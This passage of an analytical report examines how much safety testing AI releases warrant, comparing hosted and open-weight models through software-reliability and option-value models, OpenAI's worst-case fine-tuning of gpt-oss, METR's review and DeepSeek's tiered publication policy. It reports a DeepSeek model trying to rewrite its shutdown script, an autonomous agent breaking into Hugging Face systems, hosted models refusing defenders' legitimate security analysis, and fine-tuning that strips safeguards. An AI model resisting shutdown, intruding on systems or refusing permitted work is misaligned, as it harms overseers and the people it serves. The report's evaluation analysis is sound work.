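| Yearly (365 days) | fits | fits | fits | 305 |
| Quarterly (91 days) | fits | fits | fits | 31 |
| Six-weekly (42 days) | fits | fits | does not fit | 28 |

The two-month endurance test fits in a quarterly cycle, but it leaves developers only a month to write each version. If the company wants to spend at least half of every cycle writing code, it will have to drop that test when it goes quarterly. The two-week test still fits in a six-week cycle but would not fit in a two-week cycle, where only the automated test would remain.

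The company can keep the endurance test by letting it run across several cycles. If it runs one test at a time, always on the newest version, it can complete six a year. It releases almost nine versions a year, so about three in ten are never tested this way. Each result arrives at least 18 days after a newer version has replaced the one tested. This may be good enough if the versions are similar and the company can repair faults after release.

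Alternatively, the company can hold back every version until its endurance test is finished, while developers work on the next. Users still get a new version every six weeks, though each is two months old when it arrives, and the company sometimes has to run two endurance tests at once. Mozilla's test channels worked on the same principle. A slow test can then run for as long as the company is willing to hold a finished version, however often it releases.

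Browser developers use several arrangements to fit testing into shorter release cycles. When Mozilla moved Firefox to four-week releases, it let experiments with new features run for as long as they needed (Mozilla, *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle*, 2019). Firefox and Chrome both moved to two-week cycles in September 2026 (Mozilla, *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026; Mason and Ravichandran, *Fresher features, faster fixes*, 2026). Most changes to Firefox's code now trigger only a selection of the automated tests, according to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*. Mozilla runs all the tests every 20 submissions or four hours, and if one fails, engineers can test the submissions since the last full run to find the cause. Google keeps an eight-week edition of Chrome for organisations that need more time, and Chromebooks receive new versions only after separate testing,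 according to Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*.

### A prediction for AI developers

Automated benchmarks are easy to fit into a short release cycle. A computer can put the same questions to every new model and score the answers, so a developer can repeat them before each release with little staff time. Human uplift trials are harder to shorten because researchers have to recruit participants, give them enough time for a difficult task and analyse the results. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists search for ways to make a model behave dangerously, can also take a long time. Extra specialists can speed it up by working in parallel, but they can't always replace one person's long investigation.

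If AI developers respond to shorter release cycles like the company in the example, they will keep the automated benchmarks and cut back on tests with human participants. They may drop an uplift trial, rely on an earlier model's result, or finish the trial after release. Relying on an earlier result is reasonable only when the relevant ability has hardly changed, and GLM-5.3 did not meet that condition for hacking. A trial finished after release can still be useful for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the result comes too late to keep the weights private.

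The prediction is weaker for developers that are willing to delay a finished model or can pay for several trials at once. It is also based on experience with browsers, whose makers were not testing for catastrophic misuse, and an AI company might keep a slow test because the danger is greater. Model cards could help check the prediction. A card that reports new benchmark scores alongside an uplift trial from an earlier model would fit it, while a developer that released models every few weeks and completed a new trial before each one would be evidence against it.

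## How much testing does an irreversible release justify?

Another day of testing is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. If nobody can withdraw a model after release, its flaws do harm for longer, so its developer should test it for longer. However, the best testing time grows much more slowly than the harm. The same reasoning favours hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights. Developers may test too little whether they host a model or publish its weights, because other people bear much of the harm.

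### When to stop testing

Software engineers worked on this problem long before AI developers did. Rinsaka and Dohi credit Okumoto and Goel with deriving the release time that minimises a project's total expected cost, a result from 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the underlying model. Testers find many flaws at first and fewer later, because fewer remain. By day t they can expect to have found

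m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

flaws, where a is the number of flaws at the start, b is the rate at which testers find each one, and e is about 2.718. If b is 0.05 a day, testers find roughly 5% of the remaining flaws each day. The model also needs three costs:

- c1 is the cost of fixing a flaw found during testing.
- c2 is the cost of a flaw found after release. The original model counts only the repair, but c2 can also include the harm the flaw does.
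- c3 is the cost of one more day of testing, including the cost of delaying the release.

A company that tests for T days finds m(T) flaws before release and leaves a − m(T) for users. If all of those eventually cause trouble, the total cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

Finding a flaw before release instead of afterwards saves c2 − c1. On day T, testers find flaws at a rate of ab·e^(−bT), which is the slope of m(T). An extra day therefore saves about ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) and costs c3. The saving shrinks as the flaws run out, so the total cost falls for as long as the saving is larger than c3 and rises afterwards. It is lowest when the two are equal:

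ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3

Solving for T gives the best day to stop, where ln is the natural logarithm:

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

If ab(c2 − c1) is no larger than c3, even the first day of testing saves no more than it costs, and the company should release immediately. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that the best testing time can also be as long as the product's useful life, in which case the company should never release it.

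### A week of harm or six months of harm

Suppose an AI model has 20 flaws (a = 20). Testers find each flaw at a rate of 0.05 a day, each fix costs 1 unit and each day of testing costs 10. A flaw that reaches users causes 2 units of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and a fix reaches everyone in a week, the total cost of that flaw (c2) is 1 + 7 × 2 = 15. If the developer publishes the weights and people keep using flawed copies for 180 days, c2 is 1 + 180 × 2 = 361.

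| | Hosted, fixed in a week | Downloadable, 180 days of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best testing time | 7 days | 72 days |
| Flaws found before release | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| Flaws left for users | 14.3 | 0.6 |
| Total cost | 287 | 937 |
| Total cost without testing | 300 | 7,220 |

Testing hardly matters for the hosted model, and it would not be worth doing at all if fixes reached users in five days. It makes a very large difference for the downloadable model, where publishing the weights after only 7 days of testing would result in a cost of about 5,160, more than five times the minimum.

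Each flaw does about 26 times as much harm in the downloadable model, but the best testing time is only about 11 times as long. From there it grows even more slowly, because T* depends on the logarithm of the harm. Doubling the harm adds about 14 days of testing, and multiplying it by ten adds 46. If flawed copies stayed in use for almost five years instead of 180 days, the best testing time would rise from 72 days to 118. Testing for longer would reveal very little, because testers would already have found nearly everything.

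Okumoto and Goel's rule requires the company to know how many flaws there are. Dalal and Mallows found a way round this in 1988, which *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains with a simulated example. Their rule uses the number of flaws found so far. In the symbols above, testers stop on the first day T when that number is no more than

(c3/(c2 − c1))·(e^(bT) − 1)/b

For the downloadable model, this limit reaches 19.4 on day 72. If the testers had found 30 flaws by then, they would continue until at least day 80, because so many discoveries suggest that more flaws remain. The simulation in the 2016 article had 1,250 flaws, and finding one before release saved as much as a fifth of a day of testing cost. Under the rule, testing stopped on day 82, after 989 discoveries, with an estimated 261 flaws left, which matched the true number.

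In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows consider more than the cost of repairs. They count lost business opportunities among the possible costs of testing, and dissatisfied customers among the possible costs of release.

### The same flaws in four smaller releases

At the best stopping time, the expected number of flaws left is c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which does not depend on the starting number, a. A release that begins with 5 flaws should therefore go out with as many left as one that begins with 20, provided both are worth testing. If a developer splits a large release into four small ones, more flaws can reach users in total, even if the developer stops testing each one at the best time.

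| | One release with 20 flaws | Four releases with 5 flaws each |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted: testing per release | 7 days | none |
| Hosted: flaws reaching users | 14.3 | 20 |
| Downloadable: testing per release | 72 days | 44 days |
| Downloadable: total testing | 72 days | 176 days |
| Downloadable: flaws reaching users | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The developer of the downloadable model does much more testing over the year but less before each release. The hosting developer stops testing because five flaws are too few to justify even one day of testing. The hosting developer's total cost rises only from 287 to 300, while the other developer's rises from 937 to about 2,580.

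This result depends on testers finding each flaw no faster when a release is small. If they could test only the quarter of the product that changed, they might find each flaw four times as fast. Each small release would then need only a quarter of the large one's testing time, and the total number of flaws reaching users would be the same as before. Mozilla could sometimes come close to this with Firefox, but it is harder for AI developers because further training can affect the whole model.

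A developer also has reason to make easily reversed changes more often than ones that are hard to reverse. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as choosing between a cheap, reversible patch and a costly change that is harder to undo, such as a new base model. In the model, companies alternate between quiet periods and bursts of patches, and occasionally make a major change. Publishing weights doesn't fit this pattern well, because even a minor update is irreversible once people have downloaded it.

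### The value of waiting

The stopping rule balances average costs, but a company may also learn something during a delay that changes whether it releases at all. Economists first studied the value of such delays in environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea to work by Henry and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

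In the chapter's example, a landowner could clear a forest for farming. If the landowner waits one period and then clears it, the land is worth 140 in total. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it contains valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. A landowner who waits to find out can keep the forest if it does and clear it otherwise. Clearing it immediately removes that choice, because the original forest will not return. Waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the landowner can learn something in the meantime.

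An AI release can meet the same conditions. Suppose a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of a flaw that does 80 of harm per period and becomes apparent after one period of use or testing. Releasing it in the first period is worth 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 on average. In the second period, a developer that can still keep the model from users will do so if it is flawed, which makes the expected value 0.9 × 10 = 9. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, so its expected value is 2 again.

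| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model and withdraw it if it is flawed | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Publish the weights at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test for one period, then publish if there is no flaw | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Host for one period, then publish if there is no flaw | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Testing first is worth 5 more than publishing at once, even after subtracting the benefits lost by waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this net gain from the value of learning once the developer has decided to wait. The value of learning is 7 here, because a developer who waited, learned nothing and published anyway would get 2 instead of 9.

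Tests rarely find every flaw. If a test catches a share q of flaws like this one, waiting is worth 2 + 7q. This is more than the value of immediate publication, which is 4, when q is above two-sevenths, or about 29%. A test that misses most such flaws can therefore still justify a delay.

The result also depends heavily on how bad the flaw is. If the flaw caused a loss of 40 a period instead of 80, publishing at once would be worth 12 and waiting would still be worth 9. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica with a similar result. Allowing for the value of waiting justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

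### Hosting before publishing weights

In this example, hosting first does as well as permanent hosting and better than a private test followed by publication. People benefit from the model during the first period, and the developer can still keep the weights private if a serious flaw appears. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* reaches a related conclusion about custom-built business software. In its mathematical model, continuing to test after release makes the best release date earlier, yet lowers the total expected cost and makes the software more reliable throughout its life.

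Hosting first helps only if the developer might decide against publishing the weights. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly argues that pilot projects are valuable for keeping options open only if they can affect the later decision. In the example, a developer that hosted its model for one period and then published the weights regardless would get 4, the same as if it had published at once.

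Recent hosting periods have been short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot made available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, publishing the weights 11 days later. At the detection rate in the first example, 11 days is enough to find 42% of the flaws. Many thousands of users could find common flaws faster, but a rare flaw may not appear at all in that time.

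Hosting must also reveal the flaws that will matter once people have the weights. It is good at exposing mistakes that users encounter in ordinary work, but much less useful for finding out what someone could do after fine-tuning away the model's refusals, because the hosted version still has its safeguards and most users are not trying to remove them. A developer needs separate tests for that, however long it hosts the model.

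Some benefits, such as the freedom to run the model on private data, come only with the weights. Suppose downloadable weights were worth 11 a period instead of 10. Hosting first would then delay some benefits, but it would still be the better choice if it revealed more than about one in seven of these flaws.

### Why the ability to patch leads to earlier releases

Vendors that can repair a product after selling it have a reason to sell it sooner. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this choice. A car maker that finds a fault has to repair each car, so its costs rise with the number it has sold. A software company pays once to develop a patch and can then copy it to every customer for almost nothing, so the cost per customer falls as its market grows. The company therefore does well to release early with more bugs, build up a large market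 and patch the product later. Spending on patches and early release reinforce each other, because a company with a better repair system can release sooner.

Releasing early with known kinds of risk is not necessarily bad for customers, because they get to use the product sooner. The 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software company with no competitors releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The 2003 paper also considers two competing companies, and finds that the one whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first but better support afterwards.

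*Patching the Cloud* extends this work to hosted software. In its model, a vendor that runs the software for its customers makes the most profit by releasing earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run it themselves, even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects. The hosting vendor also patches a smaller share of them.

These conclusions come from economic models, not from observations of vendors. If they apply to AI, developers of closed models should test less before release than open-weight developers that face the same harm. The difference might be larger than in ordinary software. Vendors of software that customers run themselves can usually issue patches that most customers want, but someone misusing a downloaded AI model has no reason to install one.

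### When other people bear the harm

A developer decides how long to test based on the costs it expects to bear itself. Commey represents this by subtracting only part of a release's harm from the developer's profit. If we adjust the stopping rule in the same way, and the developer in the first example bears a tenth of the harm, it will test the downloadable model for 26 days instead of 72. It will not test the hosted model at all, although a week of testing would be best for society as a whole.

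The two release models may also leave developers bearing different shares of the harm. A company that hosts a model has contracts with its customers and records of what they did, so a victim may find it easier to hold the company responsible. If the hosting company bears all the harm and the open-weight developer bears less than about 4%, the open-weight developer will test less, even though each flaw in its model does 26 times as much damage. If both bear the same share, the open-weight developer will test at least as much as the hosting company. Which of them tests more therefore depends on who pays for the harm as well as how long it lasts.

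*Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar problem in decisions about land and natural resources. When a project damages the environment, private investors put more into it than is best for society.

Developers can also be too cautious about publishing weights. Commey points out that a company may keep a model closed to protect its subscription income and its hold over customers, even if wider access would help people defend themselves. Another company may publish weights too readily to undercut a competitor or make its model an industry standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A developer's choice of release model is therefore weak evidence of which option is safer.

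### Flaws that no test finds

The stopping rule assumes that testers would eventually find every flaw. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* instead describes the usual search for errors as finding only a small fraction of them. Each remaining error may be unlikely to cause a failure, but together they can cause failures quite often.

Suppose that testers could never find 2 of the 20 flaws in the first example. The best testing time for the downloadable model would fall from 72 days to 70, because there would be less to find. But the two hidden flaws would add 722 to the cost of publishing the weights, compared with 30 for the hosted model. More testing of the same kind would not help, so the developer would have to find a new kind of test, keep control of the model or accept the harm.

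Awasthi and Chaudhary describe an alternative model by Ohba in which some flaws depend on others, so testers find few at first, then many, then few again. With the same rate of 0.05, a week of testing would find about one of the 20 flaws instead of six. Tests for dangerous capabilities may follow this pattern, since researchers often need time to build tools and tasks before they learn anything. If so, a very short evaluation could be close to useless even when a longer one would be worthwhile.

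Fixing flaws can create new ones too, as *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* acknowledges, and the stopping rule makes no allowance for this.

### Harm without a sensible average

To use the stopping rule, a developer has to estimate c2, the average cost of a flaw that escapes. It can use past cases to estimate this for crashes or wrong answers, but there may be no useful record for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A moderate error doesn't make the result useless, because testing time depends on the logarithm of c2. In the example, an estimate that is ten times too low shortens testing by 46 days, which is serious but still leaves weeks of testing.

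Some harms may have no finite average. If a disaster ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average, which keeps growing as the analyst includes larger disasters. The best testing time would then depend on where the analyst stopped. Disasters do have some maximum size in practice, but nobody knows how likely the largest ones are. This is one argument for rules based on what a model can do instead of estimates of average harm.

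Commey's calculations also require the user to supply a number for the loss from a catastrophe. The OECD chapter argues that waiting can still be valuable when nobody knows the probabilities, because people may learn them in the meantime. It leaves open how many problems of this kind the method can handle.

Regulators face the same difficulty when they decide how much testing to require. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that under European Union law, an obligation must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They find no established method for deciding when an AI evaluation meets this standard, so regulators have to rely heavily on judgement.

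### Closed models can escape too

Withdrawing a hosted model works only if nobody else has a copy. According to Commey, a determined group could get around the restriction by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, or training a similar model on the hosted model's answers (distillation).

Even a small chance of a leak can justify much more testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone copies the hosted model in the first example, and that a copy would do harm for 180 days. The average harm from each flaw then rises from 14 to 48.6, and the best testing time rises from 7 days to 32. The developer of a closed model therefore needs to consider how secure the model is when deciding how much to test. A distilled copy may do less harm than the original would, because it may lack some of the original's abilities.

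### What delay costs users and defenders

Testing delays a model's benefits as well as its harms. If the loss from each day of delay is 20 instead of 10 in the first example, the best testing time for the downloadable model falls from 72 days to 58, and the hosted model is not worth testing at all. This loss can include security work that people could have done with the model.

Commey describes such a need at Hugging Face, which disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff completed the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.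 The incident shows how a developer's control over a model can obstruct defenders. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

Withholding weights also delays some people more than others. A state agency may be able to steal a model or obtain an equivalent, while a small hospital has to wait for a public release. Commey compares four policies: permanent restricted access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. The comparison accounts for how quickly attackers and defenders can find substitutes, how much ordinary misuse public access adds, and the loss from being unable to recall the weights.

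Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publication with few restrictions in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

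Early access is useful only if defenders act on it in time. Suppose defenders take two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers take three months on average to find a substitute for the withheld model. In Commey's model, a one-year head start then has only an 11% chance of getting protection in place before attackers or the public have the capability. Extending the head start indefinitely barely improves that chance. If defenders also took three months on average, the one-year head start would succeed about half the time.

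## Which extra tests does publishing weights call for, and who runs them?

People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train it further, so a developer that publishes weights needs to test the model under those conditions too. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by building a more dangerous version, and concluded that even this version was less capable overall than o3, a model it already hosted. Most open-weight developers seem to do much less. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek set stricter conditions for publishing weights than for hosting. Those conditions depend partly on how capable other companies' models are, so they loosen as those models improve.

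### Why testing the released version is not enough

A test of a hosted service measures the model and its filters together, so it doesn't show what a downloaded copy can do without those filters. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can bring out harmful behaviour, so a company that adapts a model for its customers may weaken the safeguards by accident. Some training methods make safeguards harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any of them.

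A developer can test the same model in at least four conditions, and each answers a different question.

| What the developer tests | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The hosted service, with its filters on | How well the whole service resists misuse |
| The weights as released, without filters | What someone can do with an unaltered download |
| The weights after training to stop refusals | What the model can already do but declines to do |
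| The weights after further training in a dangerous field | Roughly the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the model |

A model can behave very differently with and without its provider's filters. When the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who relied on the lower figure would have greatly underestimated how often a downloaded copy might do this.

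Further training in a dangerous field is the hardest condition to test, because the testers have to be about as good at training the model as the attackers they worry about. If they train it badly, the model will look safer than it is.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests. He pointed out on X that nobody can take weights back once they are published. OpenAI released the model in early August, about three weeks later than planned.

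*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Developers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead considered an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods. They made one version that almost never refused and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

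These are two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The researchers left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that respect and a little more training was unlikely to change this. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

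The researchers compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They also compared their versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High in both fields. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what someone might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards.

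| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss and o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss and other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | gpt-oss one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | o3 better | gpt-oss slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | o3 better | no clear difference |
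| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished instructions) | o3 better | gpt-oss clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | similar | gpt-oss about 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | o3 better | no comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | both scored zero without hints | no comparison |

SecureBio is a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. It finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its tests included neither model.

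On biology questions that called for long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from using a web browser. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The original model never refused the tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that solving three-quarters of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws might manage that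 many, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

The cybersecurity result may not hold for newer models, since Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through later training alone. However, Z.ai was improving its own model, which is different from an attacker adapting someone else's.

### How far the results supported the release

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. They thought the worst-case version was below o3 on average, and therefore below the High capability threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but OpenAI also considers how someone might cause harm and what safeguards are available.

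The conclusion depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold, and in biology the gap may have been small. The worst-case gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The conclusion about cybersecurity was better supported, because OpenAI judged its models to be well below High there and none of them could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

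A real attacker might also do better than OpenAI's researchers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had relatively little training data, used simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they expected to be about as capable as the released one. Most of their biology tests measured harmless laboratory skills as a substitute for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

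The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so they compared its worst case with something closer to the others' ordinary performance. Because an attacker could have retrained those models too, the comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss would add. This makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more convincing.

If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute level of danger as well as its marginal risk.

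The study also tested data filtering, a safeguard that downloaders cannot simply switch off. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. If this had worked well, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini. Casper and colleagues cite other research in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, so the method can work, but a developer needs to test whether it has worked in its own model.

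### What METR reviewed and what it did not

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, to criticise the method before the final experiments on gpt-oss. It had first tried the method on an older model, o4-mini, and gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on the retrained o4-mini. This trial let the reviewers find weaknesses before the final experiments, which is useful when there is little time between finishing a model and releasing it.

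METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests with a human comparison on which o3 had not already beaten experts, so a model's score on it could determine whether the model was rated High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested every model. It also gave the worst-case version of the model more of the kind of training needed for ProtocolQA, showed how the model performed with its refusals removed, and stated more clearly the sort of attacker it had in mind.

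OpenAI reported in its model card that it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations. METR's table lists eight, perhaps because METR counted one of the urgent recommendations as only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for bringing out more of the model's abilities but only two of the six for additional evaluations. The review therefore strengthened the tests OpenAI had already planned more than it widened their range.

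OpenAI had asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This would have ruled out many slow tests, such as a large trial with human participants. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes its own version, which someone with far less money could then use.

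METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Outsiders can therefore check that the worst-case gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to OpenAI's thresholds for High.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It did not change its conclusions during that process, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

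### How many developers run such tests?

OpenAI's approach is unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, argues that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4, and reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as the larger and smaller versions of gpt-oss.

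Only one of the 37 families met all four. Most, meaning at least 19, met none, so at most 17 met some but not all. Some developers may have done more testing than they disclosed, and these counts don't show how many families were capable enough for a missing test to matter much. Even so, tests designed for open weights were not normal practice in this period, and too many families fell short to blame a few careless companies.

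Money is probably only part of the reason. A computing budget of a few million dollars, like that of OpenAI's imagined attacker, is small beside the hundreds of millions it costs to train a leading model, but it is much harder for a small developer to justify. Even OpenAI did not have the capacity to retrain all the models it used for comparison. Such tests also need experts to choose the training data carefully, as Wallace and colleagues note, and a company that makes general-purpose chatbots may not employ biologists who can do that.

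Once the weights are public, outside researchers can run the tests themselves and study the model in ways that a hosted service rarely permits. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Findings from such research can help a developer decide about its next model, but they come too late to affect the release that made them possible. The developer therefore needs to run the tests itself before release or give outsiders the weights in advance.

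### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

DeepSeek's 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December 2026, requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, so a model that is safe enough to host does not automatically qualify for publication. DeepSeek remains committed to publishing weights because it believes this helps research and lets outsiders examine its models and users keep their data on their own machines.

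The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Chinese news report (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's evaluators ask in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can depend on whether DeepSeek hosts the model or publishes its weights, so whenever it plans to publish the weights, it tests the model without service-level safeguards.

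DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three tiers in each risk area. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available at the time. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the conditions.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | pass the standard evaluations |
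| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | committee approval and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. According to 观察者网's Chinese report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the company refers to five kinds of red line from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

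DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area because a model with an unremarkable overall ranking can still be among the best at one dangerous task. Suppose a model is L3 for cyberattacks but L1 for chemistry and biology, for manipulation, and for loss of control. DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a safety margin for cyberattacks, but it might still host the model.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss illustrate how the tiers would work. In biology, the worst-case version was roughly level with or better than the best open-weight models in 2025 and mostly behind o3, so it would probably have been L2. The results don't establish its tier for cyberattacks, because OpenAI compared its hacking scores only with o3. Under DeepSeek's rules, a developer would have to test rival open-weight models in every risk area.

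For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering the training data is one possible safeguard, though OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that it can help less than hoped. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

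Before DeepSeek publishes the weights of any L2 or L3 model, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek can invite outside experts if it considers this necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model's safety must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This may protect the evaluators from pressure to meet a launch date, but some committee members come from teams with an interest in launching the model.

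### Limits that move as rivals release models

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If a rival then publishes weights that score 75, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The upper limit also moves, so a model that scores 85 would be L3 today but L2 after a closed competitor reached 95.

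Developers have a good argument for taking rival models into account. If anyone can already download a model that scores 75, publishing one that scores 70 may give attackers little they don't have. Holding it back would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful model without making anyone much safer. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss and gave this comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were out.

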